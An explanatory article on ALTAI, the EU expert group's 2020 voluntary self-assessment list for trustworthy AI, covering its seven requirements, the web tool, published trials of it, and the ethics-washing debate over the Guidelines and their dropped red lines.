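# ALTAI: the EU expert group's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI

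## What the assessment list is and what it asks

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a voluntary questionnaire that an organisation fills in about an AI system it builds, buys or uses. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published it on 17 July 2020 as a document and a web tool. Its questions follow seven requirements that the group set out a year earlier, including human oversight, safety, privacy and fairness. Nobody outside the organisation checks the answers.

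### From the Guidelines to the list

The Commission announced a European strategy on AI in April 2018 and set up the expert group that June. The group's 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society, and served until June 2020. In April 2019 they published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines). One member publicly criticised how the Guidelines were drafted.

The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with the applicable laws, ethical AI adheres to ethical principles and values, and robust AI holds up both technically and in its social setting. As Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, point out, the Guidelines do not deal with the lawful part, so nobody should read them as legal advice. They start from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy,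 prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why). Seven requirements put these principles into more practical terms:

1. human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own and supervise the system
2. technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, works reliably and does not harm people
3. privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and looks after the quality of all its data
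4. transparency: people can trace and understand how the system reaches its results
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities
6. societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society at large, future generations included
7. accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, and auditors can examine it

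The Guidelines also contained a first draft of the assessment list. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) describes this draft as a tree, in which each requirement branches into sub-requirements and each sub-requirement into questions. For example, technical robustness and safety had a sub-requirement on resilience to attack, which included the question of whether the organisation had assessed which forms of attack its system could be vulnerable to.

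The group then piloted the draft from 26 June to 1 December 2019, according to *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a summary on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. Over 350 participants took part, according to the European Commission's official download page, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. They could respond through an online survey, in-depth interviews or the AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, published by DataEthics.eu, whose co-founder Gry Hasselbalch sat in the expert group, reports that there were fifty interviews and that the survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents.

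Participants criticized the draft's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's home page for the web tool, lists the changes the group made in response. The group shortened the list so that it takes less effort to go through, made the wording consistent, and removed duplicate questions. It added jumps so that respondents can skip questions made irrelevant by an earlier answer. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways.

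Amram, Cignoni and colleagues (2022) quote some of those adjectives in *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, where they worked through a checklist for a tool that detects skin cancer. They suggested that an independent adviser might have to interpret phrases such as "meaningful interactions and appropriate human oversight and control". They call their checklist ALTAI, but the quoted phrase comes from the 2019 draft.

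### The seven sections

The published list does not give every question its own number, so readers' counts differ. Borg and colleagues, who applied the list to an emergency-braking system for cars, numbered the questions themselves and counted 69 main questions. The brackets here show their count for each subsection.

| Requirement | Subsections | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human agency and autonomy (6); human oversight (5) | 11 |
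| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security (6); general safety (5); accuracy (5); reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility (5) | 21 |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy (2); data governance (4) | 6 |
| Transparency | Traceability (1); explainability (2); communication (2) | 5 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias (5); accessibility and universal design (4); stakeholder participation (1) | 10 |
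| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental well-being (2); impact on work and skills (5); impact on society at large or democracy (1) | 8 |
| Accountability | Auditability (2); risk management (6) | 8 |

Many main questions have sub-questions, which bring the total to more than a hundred. Amram and colleagues counted 63 questions in the draft, so the final list may be no shorter even if only its main questions are counted, though the two counts may treat sub-questions differently.

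The sections vary greatly in length. Technical robustness and safety has three in ten of the main questions, four times as many as transparency. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, read its length as a sign of how urgent the expert group considered risk and safety. Borg and colleagues thought the section covered too much and proposed splitting it in two. They also found that most of the accountability questions overlap with those on robustness or transparency, so the expert group's effort to remove duplicates did not fully succeed.

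**Human agency and oversight.** The opening questions cover how the system affects its users, including whether they could be confused about whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and whether the system could unintentionally interfere with their decisions. Others cover over-reliance and the attachment people may form to a system that behaves socially. The oversight questions cover who monitors the system and how they can intervene, for example whether there is a "stop" button or another safe way to abort an operation.

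**Technical robustness and safety.** The organisation reports whether it has tested the system with simulated attacks (red-teaming and penetration testing) and whether it has defined risks, and ways to measure them, for each specific use. It also answers questions about how it monitors accuracy and its procedure for handling low-confidence results. The questions are broad, and Borg and colleagues observe that the organisation has to make its own case that its measures are sufficient.

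Much of the **privacy and data governance** section restates duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, such as appointing a data protection officer, minimising data, and respecting the rights to withdraw consent and to be forgotten. One question goes further and covers the privacy implications of non-personal training data.

The transparency questions cover whether the organisation can trace which data the system used to reach a particular decision and whether it explained the decision to users. For chatbots, they also cover whether the organisation tells people that they are talking to a machine.

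**Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The main question is whether the organisation has a strategy to avoid unfair bias in the input data and the design of the algorithm. Respondents also state whether people can report bias and whether those with disabilities can use the interface. The organisation must supply its own definition of fairness. The list contains no candidate definitions, which Borg and colleagues call a major issue. This section has one fewer main question than human agency and oversight, but its many sub-questions make it the second longest in the list.

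The questions on **societal and environmental well-being** cover energy use and carbon emissions, the risk that workers lose skills, and possible harm to society at large or to democracy.

In the accountability section, the organisation reports whether it has considered an ethics review board, whether people harmed by the system can obtain redress, and whether independent third parties can audit the system. The last question is about whether an audit is possible, so an organisation can answer yes even if no one has audited the system.

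Many questions in every section begin with "Did you". An honest yes shows that a procedure exists but gives little information about how well the system performs. A company whose model is often wrong can truthfully state that it monitors and documents accuracy. Some later users of the list have tried to close this gap. For example, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a paper on medical AI, pairs the requirements with evidence that a developer could produce, such as controls for overruling the system or reports from penetration tests.

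### Before the questionnaire

The expert group recommends that an organisation carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment first. This is an examination, before anyone uses the system, of how it could affect rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights*, a page of the web tool, offers four groups of questions for it, which draw on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter:

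- **Discrimination.** Could the system disadvantage people on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age? Does the organisation have processes to test for this during development and use, and to put it right?
- **Children.** Does the system respect the rights of the child, including the child's best interests? Are there processes to detect and remedy harm to children?
- **Privacy.** Does the system protect personal data in line with the GDPR? Has the organisation examined whether it needs a data protection impact assessment, and whether its use of data is necessary and proportionate?
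- **Expression and assembly.** Could the system limit a person's freedom to voice an opinion, join a peaceful demonstration or join a union?

In the Guidelines, fundamental rights had been part of the requirement on human agency and oversight. Moving them to a preliminary step had a consequence for the score. Radclyffe and colleagues note that the web tool does not include the rights assessment, so an organisation that skips it, or does badly in it, gets the same result as one that does well. They call this an urgent oversight, since a breach of fundamental rights is about the most serious thing an assessment could uncover. They add that private companies do not commonly carry out such assessments, which usually accompany new legislation. (The EU's AI Act has a rights assessment of its own.)

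The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* calls for people from several professions to complete the questionnaire together. It lists designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal or compliance officers, managers, and the front-end staff who will work with the system. A team that cannot answer a question and finds no help on the AI Alliance page should seek outside advice.

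The team may also leave out elements of the list or add its own, depending on the system and the sector. This makes sense because the same list is used for both chatbots and car brakes, and questions about emotional attachment don't apply to a car brake. As a result, two organisations can both report completing the list after answering rather different questions.

### The web tool, step by step

Barry O'Sullivan, the group's vice-chair, and a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork built the web version. After registering, the user works through seven sections, one for each requirement, with a glossary and examples beside the questions. Some questions offer a choice of answers and others take typed text. Colours mark what each item is for:

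- Questions on a white background describe the features of the system.
- Answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations that the user receives at the end.
- Text in red invites the organisation to rate its own compliance with the requirement.

Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) used the tool in trials of health technology for older people. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, they give the scale for these ratings as 0 ("non-existing"), 1 ("completely inadequate"), 2 ("almost adequate"), 3 ("adequate") and 4 ("fully adequate"). They also report that the tool presents different questions depending on earlier answers.

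An imaginary hospital with software that sorts X-rays by urgency can illustrate how these steps apply to human oversight. The hospital's team first states whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, or whether people oversee it, and in which way. The list distinguishes three forms of oversight, which Pratesi and Siebert explain in *Human Agency and Oversight*. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor it in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social effects, and can decide when to use it or whether to use it at all. The hospital's radiologists monitor the sorting but do not approve each case, so the team chooses "on the loop".

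The team next reports on its precautions: whether the radiologists have been trained in oversight, whether the hospital can detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether staff can stop the software safely. If the radiologists have had no training, the tool can recommend some. Rajamäki and colleagues received such advice in two of their three trials, along with warnings against over-reliance on the system.

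Finally, the team rates the hospital's measures on the scale from 0 to 4. The rating is the team's own judgement, so one team may choose "adequate" where a stricter one would choose "completely inadequate".

When all the sections are complete, the tool draws a radar chart with an axis for each of the seven requirements and lists its recommendations. The chart looks more exact than it is. Radclyffe and colleagues found that the tool gives users no information about how much each question contributes to the scores, or what happens to typed answers. The recommendations also don't always match the chart. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical members assessed its system and got lower scores for human agency and oversight and for societal and environmental well-being than for the other requirements, yet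 the tool made no recommendations on either. This may be because the ratings and the recommendations draw on different questions, as the colour code shows.

### What the group does not promise

The members of the expert group state in the instructions that they do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, and that they accept no liability for damage or lost profits from relying on it. They intend the results only to help an organisation find areas for improvement. The Guidelines had similarly warned that compliance with the draft list is not evidence of compliance with the law.

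The list does not come with a certificate. When it came out, Inside Global Tech noted that there was no self-certification scheme or other formal way for a company to signal that it adhered to the list. The results and recommendations are confidential and go only to the user, so a customer, a regulator or a patient sees them only if the organisation chooses to share them. In a notice on the site, the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes the web version as a prototype and encourages users not to enter personal information or intellectual property. A company that follows this advice may have to describe an unreleased product in general terms.

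The July 2020 list appears to be the only final version. The expert group's term ended before publication, and the group no longer exists. Borg and colleagues in 2021 and Radclyffe and colleagues in 2023 both made proposals for a "next revision", but neither of the European Commission's pages on the list mentions one. The download page, in a copy from April 2025, and the AI Alliance page, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, both still offer the 2020 document.

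## Who has used the list and what the trials found

### Uptake

Nobody appears to have published a count of the organisations that have used the list. A count would be hard to compile, because the web tool shows results only to the user. Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, also noted that there seemed to be no mechanism for collecting users' experience. Most published applications of the final list come from research projects, such as the health technology trials by Rajamäki and colleagues. There is little evidence from companies, and researchers led the studies behind both company cases described below, a Dutch bank and a Norwegian resale platform.

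The EU has promoted the list mainly through Horizon Europe, its research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Applicants whose projects raise ethical issues must include an ethics self-assessment in their proposal. In its guide to this step, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), the European Commission "strongly encourage[s]" projects that involve AI to use the list to detect, assess and address risks. Stahl and Leach expected requests to apply the list to become the norm in such projects.

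The encouragement, however, applied only until the AI Act, then still a proposal, was adopted and entered into force. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Another sentence in the guide refers applicants to the list for "further detailed requirements" and has no time limit. The 2021 guide was still in use in spring 2026. Fernandez-Ranada's slides for Horizon Europe participants, *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), cite it, as does the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). The university also quotes a standard requirement that grant holders "must follow" the Commission's guide.

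A funded AI project still has to follow guidance that points to the list, but the obligation is weak. The guide's checklist calls for explanations of how the project will avoid bias and respect human rights, and sometimes for a risk assessment, but not for a completed ALTAI, so a project could meet these requirements without using the web tool.

At least one related programme, Eurostars, has dropped the list. Eurostars funds research by small companies, and Horizon Europe pays part of its costs. The AI section of its ethics guide, Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), is nearly identical to the one in the Commission's guide and keeps the seven requirements. But for further detail it refers applicants to the AI Act instead of ALTAI, which the Commission's guide names.

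### One team, one system

Borg and colleagues carried out the most detailed published trial on a single system, SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, the software passes a camera image to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network recognises a pedestrian. The team answered the list's questions in the name of a fictitious supplier, "Company X". Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two more revised them with ethics in mind, and four from an engineering company checked the result.

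By their numbering, 18 of the 69 main questions did not apply. An emergency brake sends signals to the rest of the car, and the carmaker decides what the driver sees and hears. The team therefore set aside the questions on emotional attachment, on telling users that they are dealing with a machine, and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They also set aside the question on redress, because the driver remains responsible, and all eight questions on societal and environmental well-being, which they considered too broad for one supplier. This last exclusion is debatable, because the list includes questions about energy use and one planned version of SMIRK would retrain its neural network every night in every car.

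Other questions applied but repeated each other, chiefly those on accountability. The team made three proposals for a revised list:

- separate versions for the concept, development and operation of a system, since the current questions often seem to assume a finished product
- versions for particular industries, starting with examples from fields such as medicine, finance and cars
- a better structure, with less repetition, a split of the long robustness section, and a number for every question

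They also concluded that existing safety and security certificates for cars would largely satisfy the robustness section. If so, the list adds least in industries that already have strict standards.

Company X is fictional, so its answers partly describe how a good supplier would behave. For example, all its employees attend fairness training. The study is useful evidence of which questions suit a car component, but it can't show whether the list would expose a weakness in a real company.

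The trial at the Dutch bank comes closer to that. In *Applying the ALTAI framework to a credit scoring algorithm for mortgages*, Barrué, Cortés and colleagues used the list as the basis for interviews at De Volksbank, a state-owned bank with 3.2 million customers. The bank's model estimates the risk that a mortgage applicant will default and shows a red, amber or green light to an employee, who makes the final decision.

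The interviews revealed several gaps. Staff had reported algorithmic bias twice. The bank responded by giving users instructions without changing the algorithm, and neither report led to a systematic search for bias. Employees agreed that the model should be fair, but the bank had no settled definition of fairness and no measure of it. It also had not systematically trained the employees who used the model.

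The questionnaire alone would probably not have found this. Interviewees took "risk" to mean credit risk, when the question was about risk to people. They took "discrimination" to mean telling good debtors from bad ones, which is the model's purpose. Someone filling in the form alone could have answered a question about unfair treatment with a statement about accuracy. Barrué and colleagues had to reword and explain the questions, and they concluded that the list has limited use as an independent self-assessment but can be valuable input for interviews. One interviewee reported a deeper awareness of ethical questions and credited it largely to the conversation. Barrué and colleagues did not give other staff the questionnaire on its own for comparison.

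In the third case, developers scored their own system. Vivel-Couso, Vila-Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images*, built AgeX, which estimates a patient's age from dental X-rays and explains the estimate in words. Courts and migration authorities use such estimates to decide whether someone is a minor. The team gave AgeX an average of 4.40 out of 5 on the list. Its lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. (Rajamäki and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 4, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

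The assessment led the team to add a disclaimer that dentists remain responsible for decisions. They judged that the other five requirements needed no changes, because AgeX is a research prototype. Yet they also write that addressing the ethical issues in the self-assessment helps ensure that the system is trustworthy enough for real-world use. A self-awarded score is not enough to support that claim. Seven dental experts rated the system's explanations, and the team excluded the expert who had helped with development, but they took no such precaution with the trustworthiness score.

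### A survey across the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year research project in neuroscience and computing that involved more than 500 people and received over €400 million from the EU. In January 2021, an ethics review required it to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach, who worked in its ethics group, turned the list into an online survey and sent it to all parts of the project that October.

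Stahl and Leach analysed 115 responses. Of these respondents, 75 did not work with AI and left the survey at that point. Another 26 worked with AI but did not consider their system "significant", meaning designed to interact with people in a way that could affect them or society. Only 14 went on to the ethical questions. The other 101 had left based on their own judgement, and Stahl and Leach found that researchers were often unsure whether the definition of AI covered their work.

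Respondents first answered yes or no to most of the remaining questions, and those who saw a possible problem then described their precautions. Eight of the 14 thought a fault, an attack or misuse could make their system harmful. Four thought their training data might be biased or lack diversity, and two thought their system might affect privacy or personal integrity.

Several respondents acknowledged a problem in principle but set it aside. One considered the system "too far from an end-product" to worry about accessibility. Others described explainability, privacy or environmental effects as "application-specific", leaving them to whoever later built a product. A respondent whose data came from particular regions acknowledged the bias but denied that it raised any issue of discrimination. Another, who was training a neural network, had not built ethics into its development and saw no ethical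 concerns.

Some of these answers are reasonable, since a researcher can't make an interface accessible before it exists. But postponing a question only works if someone returns to it, and by then someone else may be responsible for the system. Stahl and Leach warned that researchers who use such a list at the research stage may try to consider every conceivable consequence, or may ignore all consequences because these are uncertain. The list gives little guidance on how likely a consequence must be before it deserves action.

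Stahl and Leach acknowledge the limits of their test. They did not carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, and they changed some questions and added others. They surveyed individuals, although the expert group recommends that multidisciplinary teams complete the list. Many respondents did not see themselves as AI researchers, and 14 people are too few for statistical conclusions. Stahl and Leach argue that their experience is relevant because other projects will be tempted to use the list in the same way. The survey shows how busy researchers respond to such questions but gives little information about how trustworthy their systems were.

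### Four assessments of one recommender

None of these trials could show whether different people would give the same system the same score. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud tested this in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (2026), using a Norwegian platform for buying and selling used goods. The platform's operator had bought an AI component that recommends products based on users' browsing, purchases and demographics.

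The three authors acted as analysts, with expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They first tried out the section on human agency and oversight separately and discussed where their readings differed. Each then completed the whole web tool alone. A senior manager and a senior technical employee completed it together for the operator. The scores for two of the requirements, on a scale that starts at 0, were roughly as follows:

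| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | about 3 | about 3 | about 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | about 3 | below 1 | about 1 to 1.5 |

(For Analyst 2, Tokas and colleagues state only that most requirements scored around 3.)

The operator gave its system the highest score for transparency, even though its staff could not answer several questions about how the component worked. But it scored itself at about 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, mostly lower than Analyst 2 did. The assessors agreed most on technical robustness and safety, which they all scored low.

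Tokas and colleagues give several causes for the spread. The analysts had no full description of the model, its training data or any tests for bias, because the supplier held that information. Many questions were broad enough to be read in different ways. The tool had no "don't know" option, so an assessor without information had to guess, and a low score could mean either that the system was poor or that the assessor could not tell. Value judgements also contributed, since two people with the same facts may disagree about what counts as fair.

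The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because the assessors differed in several of these ways at once. Analyst 1 and the operator may have disagreed on transparency because they knew different things, read the questions differently or had different standards. Researchers could separate these causes by giving every assessor the supplier's full documentation and letting them mark what they did not know. Any remaining disagreement would come from the wording or from values. Tokas and colleagues chose not to seek the supplier's documents because they wanted to test the list under the conditions that buyers usually face.

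Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores have low inter-rater reliability, meaning they depend heavily on who does the scoring. One recommender and four assessments are too few to estimate how much assessors usually disagree, and the disagreement might shrink with better information. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a single team's score, such as AgeX's 4.40, as a measurement. They recommend using the charts to start a discussion about where assessors disagree and what they don't know.

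The list also worked poorly in the trial because the system was bought in. The expert group intended the list for buyers as well as developers, but the operator found it "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender, because the questions and recommendations seemed aimed at companies that develop their own algorithms. Some recommendations, such as installing a "stop button", also made little sense for an online shop. Tokas and colleagues consider the list best suited to systems that have clear boundaries, are critical enough for safety questions to matter, and were either developed in-house or bought from a fully open supplier.

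SMIRK's supplier knew the model but not what the carmaker would tell the driver. The Norwegian operator knew its customers but lacked the supplier's knowledge of the model. A single organisation can answer the whole list only if it controls both the model's development and its use, so a supplier and a buyer would often need to complete it together.

### Reviews and remedies

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham reviewed the tool and its prospects in industry in 2023. They criticised the tool's hidden weighting of answers, which makes the reliability problem worse. Even if two companies approached the questions in the same way, neither could tell why its score was higher or lower than the other's. The reviewers suggested that AI developers learn from environmental, social and governance (ESG) practice, where companies have had similar difficulty turning broad principles into routine work.

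Others have adapted the list. Stahl and Leach's survey was in effect a shorter version, and they told respondents it should take no more than 15 minutes. The screening questions saved time, but they also let people exempt themselves.

Some trials added procedures to deal with the vagueness of the questions. At De Volksbank, interviewers could rephrase a question when they noticed a misunderstanding. Before starting their assessment, Tokas and colleagues mapped the steps a buyer takes on the platform so that everyone assessed the same component. They would also like the tool to link each recommendation to the answers behind it, record how confident respondents are, and let them give some requirements more weight than others.

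Z-Inspection, a process that Roberto Zicari and colleagues developed, goes further by bringing in outside experts. A team from fields such as medicine, law, ethics and computer science first checks for conflicts of interest and agrees on what it will examine. The team then works through realistic examples of the system in use, identifies ethical problems and relates them to the seven requirements in the Guidelines. In one case, it assessed software that helps emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise cardiac arrest during calls. Outsiders can question answers that a developer would take for granted, but the process takes far more time than a questionnaire and still depends on an organisation willing to let them in.

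## The charge of ethics washing and the replies to it

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, publicly criticised the drafting of the Guidelines. His op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe* appeared in the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel in April 2019, within a day of the Guidelines. In slides from March 2019 on the European Parliament's website, he defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

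Metzinger's op-ed appeared fifteen months before the final assessment list, so he was not attacking that list. The Guidelines contained the first draft of it, but his main complaints were about industry's influence, the missing prohibitions and the idea of "trustworthy AI". Critics have since also objected that a checklist without outside checks lets a company look virtuous without giving anything up.

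In an op-ed passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted, Metzinger called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best text on the subject in the world. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes him calling their legal basis in European fundamental values "excellent" and their abstract principles "at least acceptable". Metzinger thought the text had lost its substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

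### The red lines

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group for *No red lines*, which lists four of the proposals: autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Hegemann (2019), in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, adds artificial consciousness and decisions that experts cannot trace. Metzinger told Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, that the work took six months.

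The published Guidelines contain no red lines, but the evidence about who removed them is testimony. Metzinger told Williams that "various industry representatives and others" suddenly insisted that the phrase "red lines" could not appear. Three years later, in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), he said that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed.

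Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, supports part of this. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term "red lines" disappeared.

Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a repost of a Wired article from May 2019, she describes the expert group's work as balanced and not tilted towards industry, which leaves open whether she opposed the red lines. None of these articles includes a reply from Ala-Pietilä.

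The documents confirm the change but not its cause. The draft that the group published in December 2018 already presented the disputed uses as "critical concerns", so the change came before the public consultation. Microsoft, which DigitalEurope represented in the group, wrote in a public comment that the group had "taken the right approach" in preferring "concerns" to "red lines". This shows that a large company welcomed the change, though it may have had no part in it. Hegemann found that some of the proposals survived in the final text in a weaker and vaguer form. Academic literature adds little independent evidence. For example, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* presents the removal by industry as fact, but relies on Metzinger's account. <br>

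The group's composition is better documented. In his slides, Metzinger counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four of the members are philosophers. Klöver and Fanta include lobby associations with the companies and count 26 industry members, half the group. EUobserver also counts 26, but out of 56 members, with only six from civil society organisations. It reports that internal documents show the Commission initially planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. When EUobserver asked why there were so few ethicists, a Commission spokesperson replied that the group's "intensive work didn't only focus on ethics".

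*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes industry as dominating the group, but industry's number of seats may have mattered less than how the group worked. The meeting agendas in Metzinger's slides show that the group aimed for consensus, which allows a few members, from industry or elsewhere, to block a text by threatening to leave. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, but he told EUobserver that funders did not influence his work. Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, was a company employee.

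The final list has the same gap as the Guidelines, because none of its questions rules out a use. An agency that built a system for scoring citizens could work through all seven sections and receive a chart and recommendations. The AI Act later prohibited certain uses outright.

### Whether the ethics debate delayed the law

In the op-ed, as Haggstrom quotes it, Metzinger accuses industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time" and to prevent or delay effective regulation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which compares 21 sets of guidelines, similarly argues that industry's guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and no specific laws are necessary.

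There is some evidence that work on ethics delayed work on law inside the expert group, whose second task was to recommend policy, including regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late, and that the discussion was still on hold when they wrote several months later. They add that the pause also suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

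HSF Kramer's *EU Commission Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI due to be finalised* (2019), a law firm's note from that February, states that the Guidelines were not meant to replace regulation, which the group's later policy recommendations would cover. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed a binding law in April 2021, nine months after the final list. So voluntary ethics did not prevent legislation, although the EU has since postponed some of the Act's duties. It is harder to establish whether it delayed the proposal, since nobody knows how fast the Commission would have moved without the expert group.

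The White Paper drew a different complaint from Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and a fellow member of the group. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they wrote that the Commission had drafted the paper without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results, and that members had learned of it from the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

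They also criticised the White Paper's content. They considered it too crude to reserve the strictest checks for "high-risk" sectors, because applications move between sectors. The White Paper also left out autonomous weapons. But they thought its strongest proposal was to assess AI systems before companies could sell them in Europe.

This complaint weakens the charge of buying time. If the Commission was planning mandatory checks without waiting for the group, the ethics debate was not delaying the Commission much. But the complaint also casts doubt on the defence that soft rules helped prepare hard ones, since a Commission that ignored its experts would have learned little from them.

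The 2021 proposal suggests that the Commission did learn something. EUobserver found five of the seven requirements in it, and the Commission explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were "too vague for a legal act". *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) describes the move from the Guidelines to the Act as a deliberate integration of ethics into law. It agrees with Paul Nemitz, a Commission adviser, that unenforceable codes cannot resolve conflicts of interest between corporations and the public. But it rejects the idea that one must choose between ethics and law, because laws rest on ethical judgements.

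Metzinger stood by his charge after the Commission proposed the law. In *Geist aus der Flasche*, a July 2021 interview in Forschung & Lehre, he says that large companies want only voluntary commitments and stage pseudo-debates to gain time. He concedes that industry has one good argument, that high standards could drive research to countries with lower ones.

The companies' record is more mixed than he suggests. Some have supported binding rules, at least in a form they liked. Microsoft backed a bill in Washington state that included rules on facial recognition, then opposed a version with firmer ones, according to the Wired article. Companies also keep lobbying when governments turn to legislation. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identifies 249 cases that fit patterns of industry capture in 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits.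 A sample of news coverage can't show how much this changed the law, but it shows that companies put the same kind of pressure on binding rules as on voluntary ones.

### The word "trustworthy"

Metzinger's objection to the term "trustworthy AI" does not depend on industry's involvement. He calls the term "conceptual nonsense" because, he argues, only humans can be trustworthy. He also concludes that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI can behave unethically more effectively.

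The objection depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. People rely on a clock to keep time, but they trust a friend partly because they expect goodwill. If trust requires goodwill, an AI system can be reliable but never trustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to the premise that trust involves a human quality that technologies lack. He warns that the phrase "trustworthy AI" could lead people to attribute responsibility to systems rather than to the humans behind them.

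One defence is that "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for AI that is designed, developed and used by people and organisations that can be trusted. On the list's home page, the High-Level Expert Group on AI writes of trust that the "design, development and use" of AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust. This reading suits the list, which has many questions about staff training, monitoring and redress.

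*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* defends the term on philosophical grounds. If trust is only a well-founded expectation, trustworthy AI is hard to distinguish from reliable AI, but if trust requires goodwill, the term is a category error. To avoid both problems, the paper treats trust in AI systems and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. Trust in AI systems would then cover the ethical values involved in how people design and use a system.

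Metzinger softened his criticism in 2020, when he and Coeckelbergh repeated the conceptual objection but called the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". *The Ethics of Terminology* (Deroy, 2023) critically examines the legal, communicative and other reasons for keeping phrases like "trustworthy AI" in official documents. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) finds that the field still has no widely agreed definition.

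The shorthand is harmless as long as readers keep the organisation in mind. But a company with bad aims could truthfully rate a robust, well-documented system highly, and readers would learn little about those aims from the resulting chart.

### A checklist without outside checks

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics washing as the use of ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. The assessment list is not binding, and without a certificate it is also a rather weak reputational asset. A company can publish its scores, but after the Norwegian trial, outsiders have little reason to rely on them.

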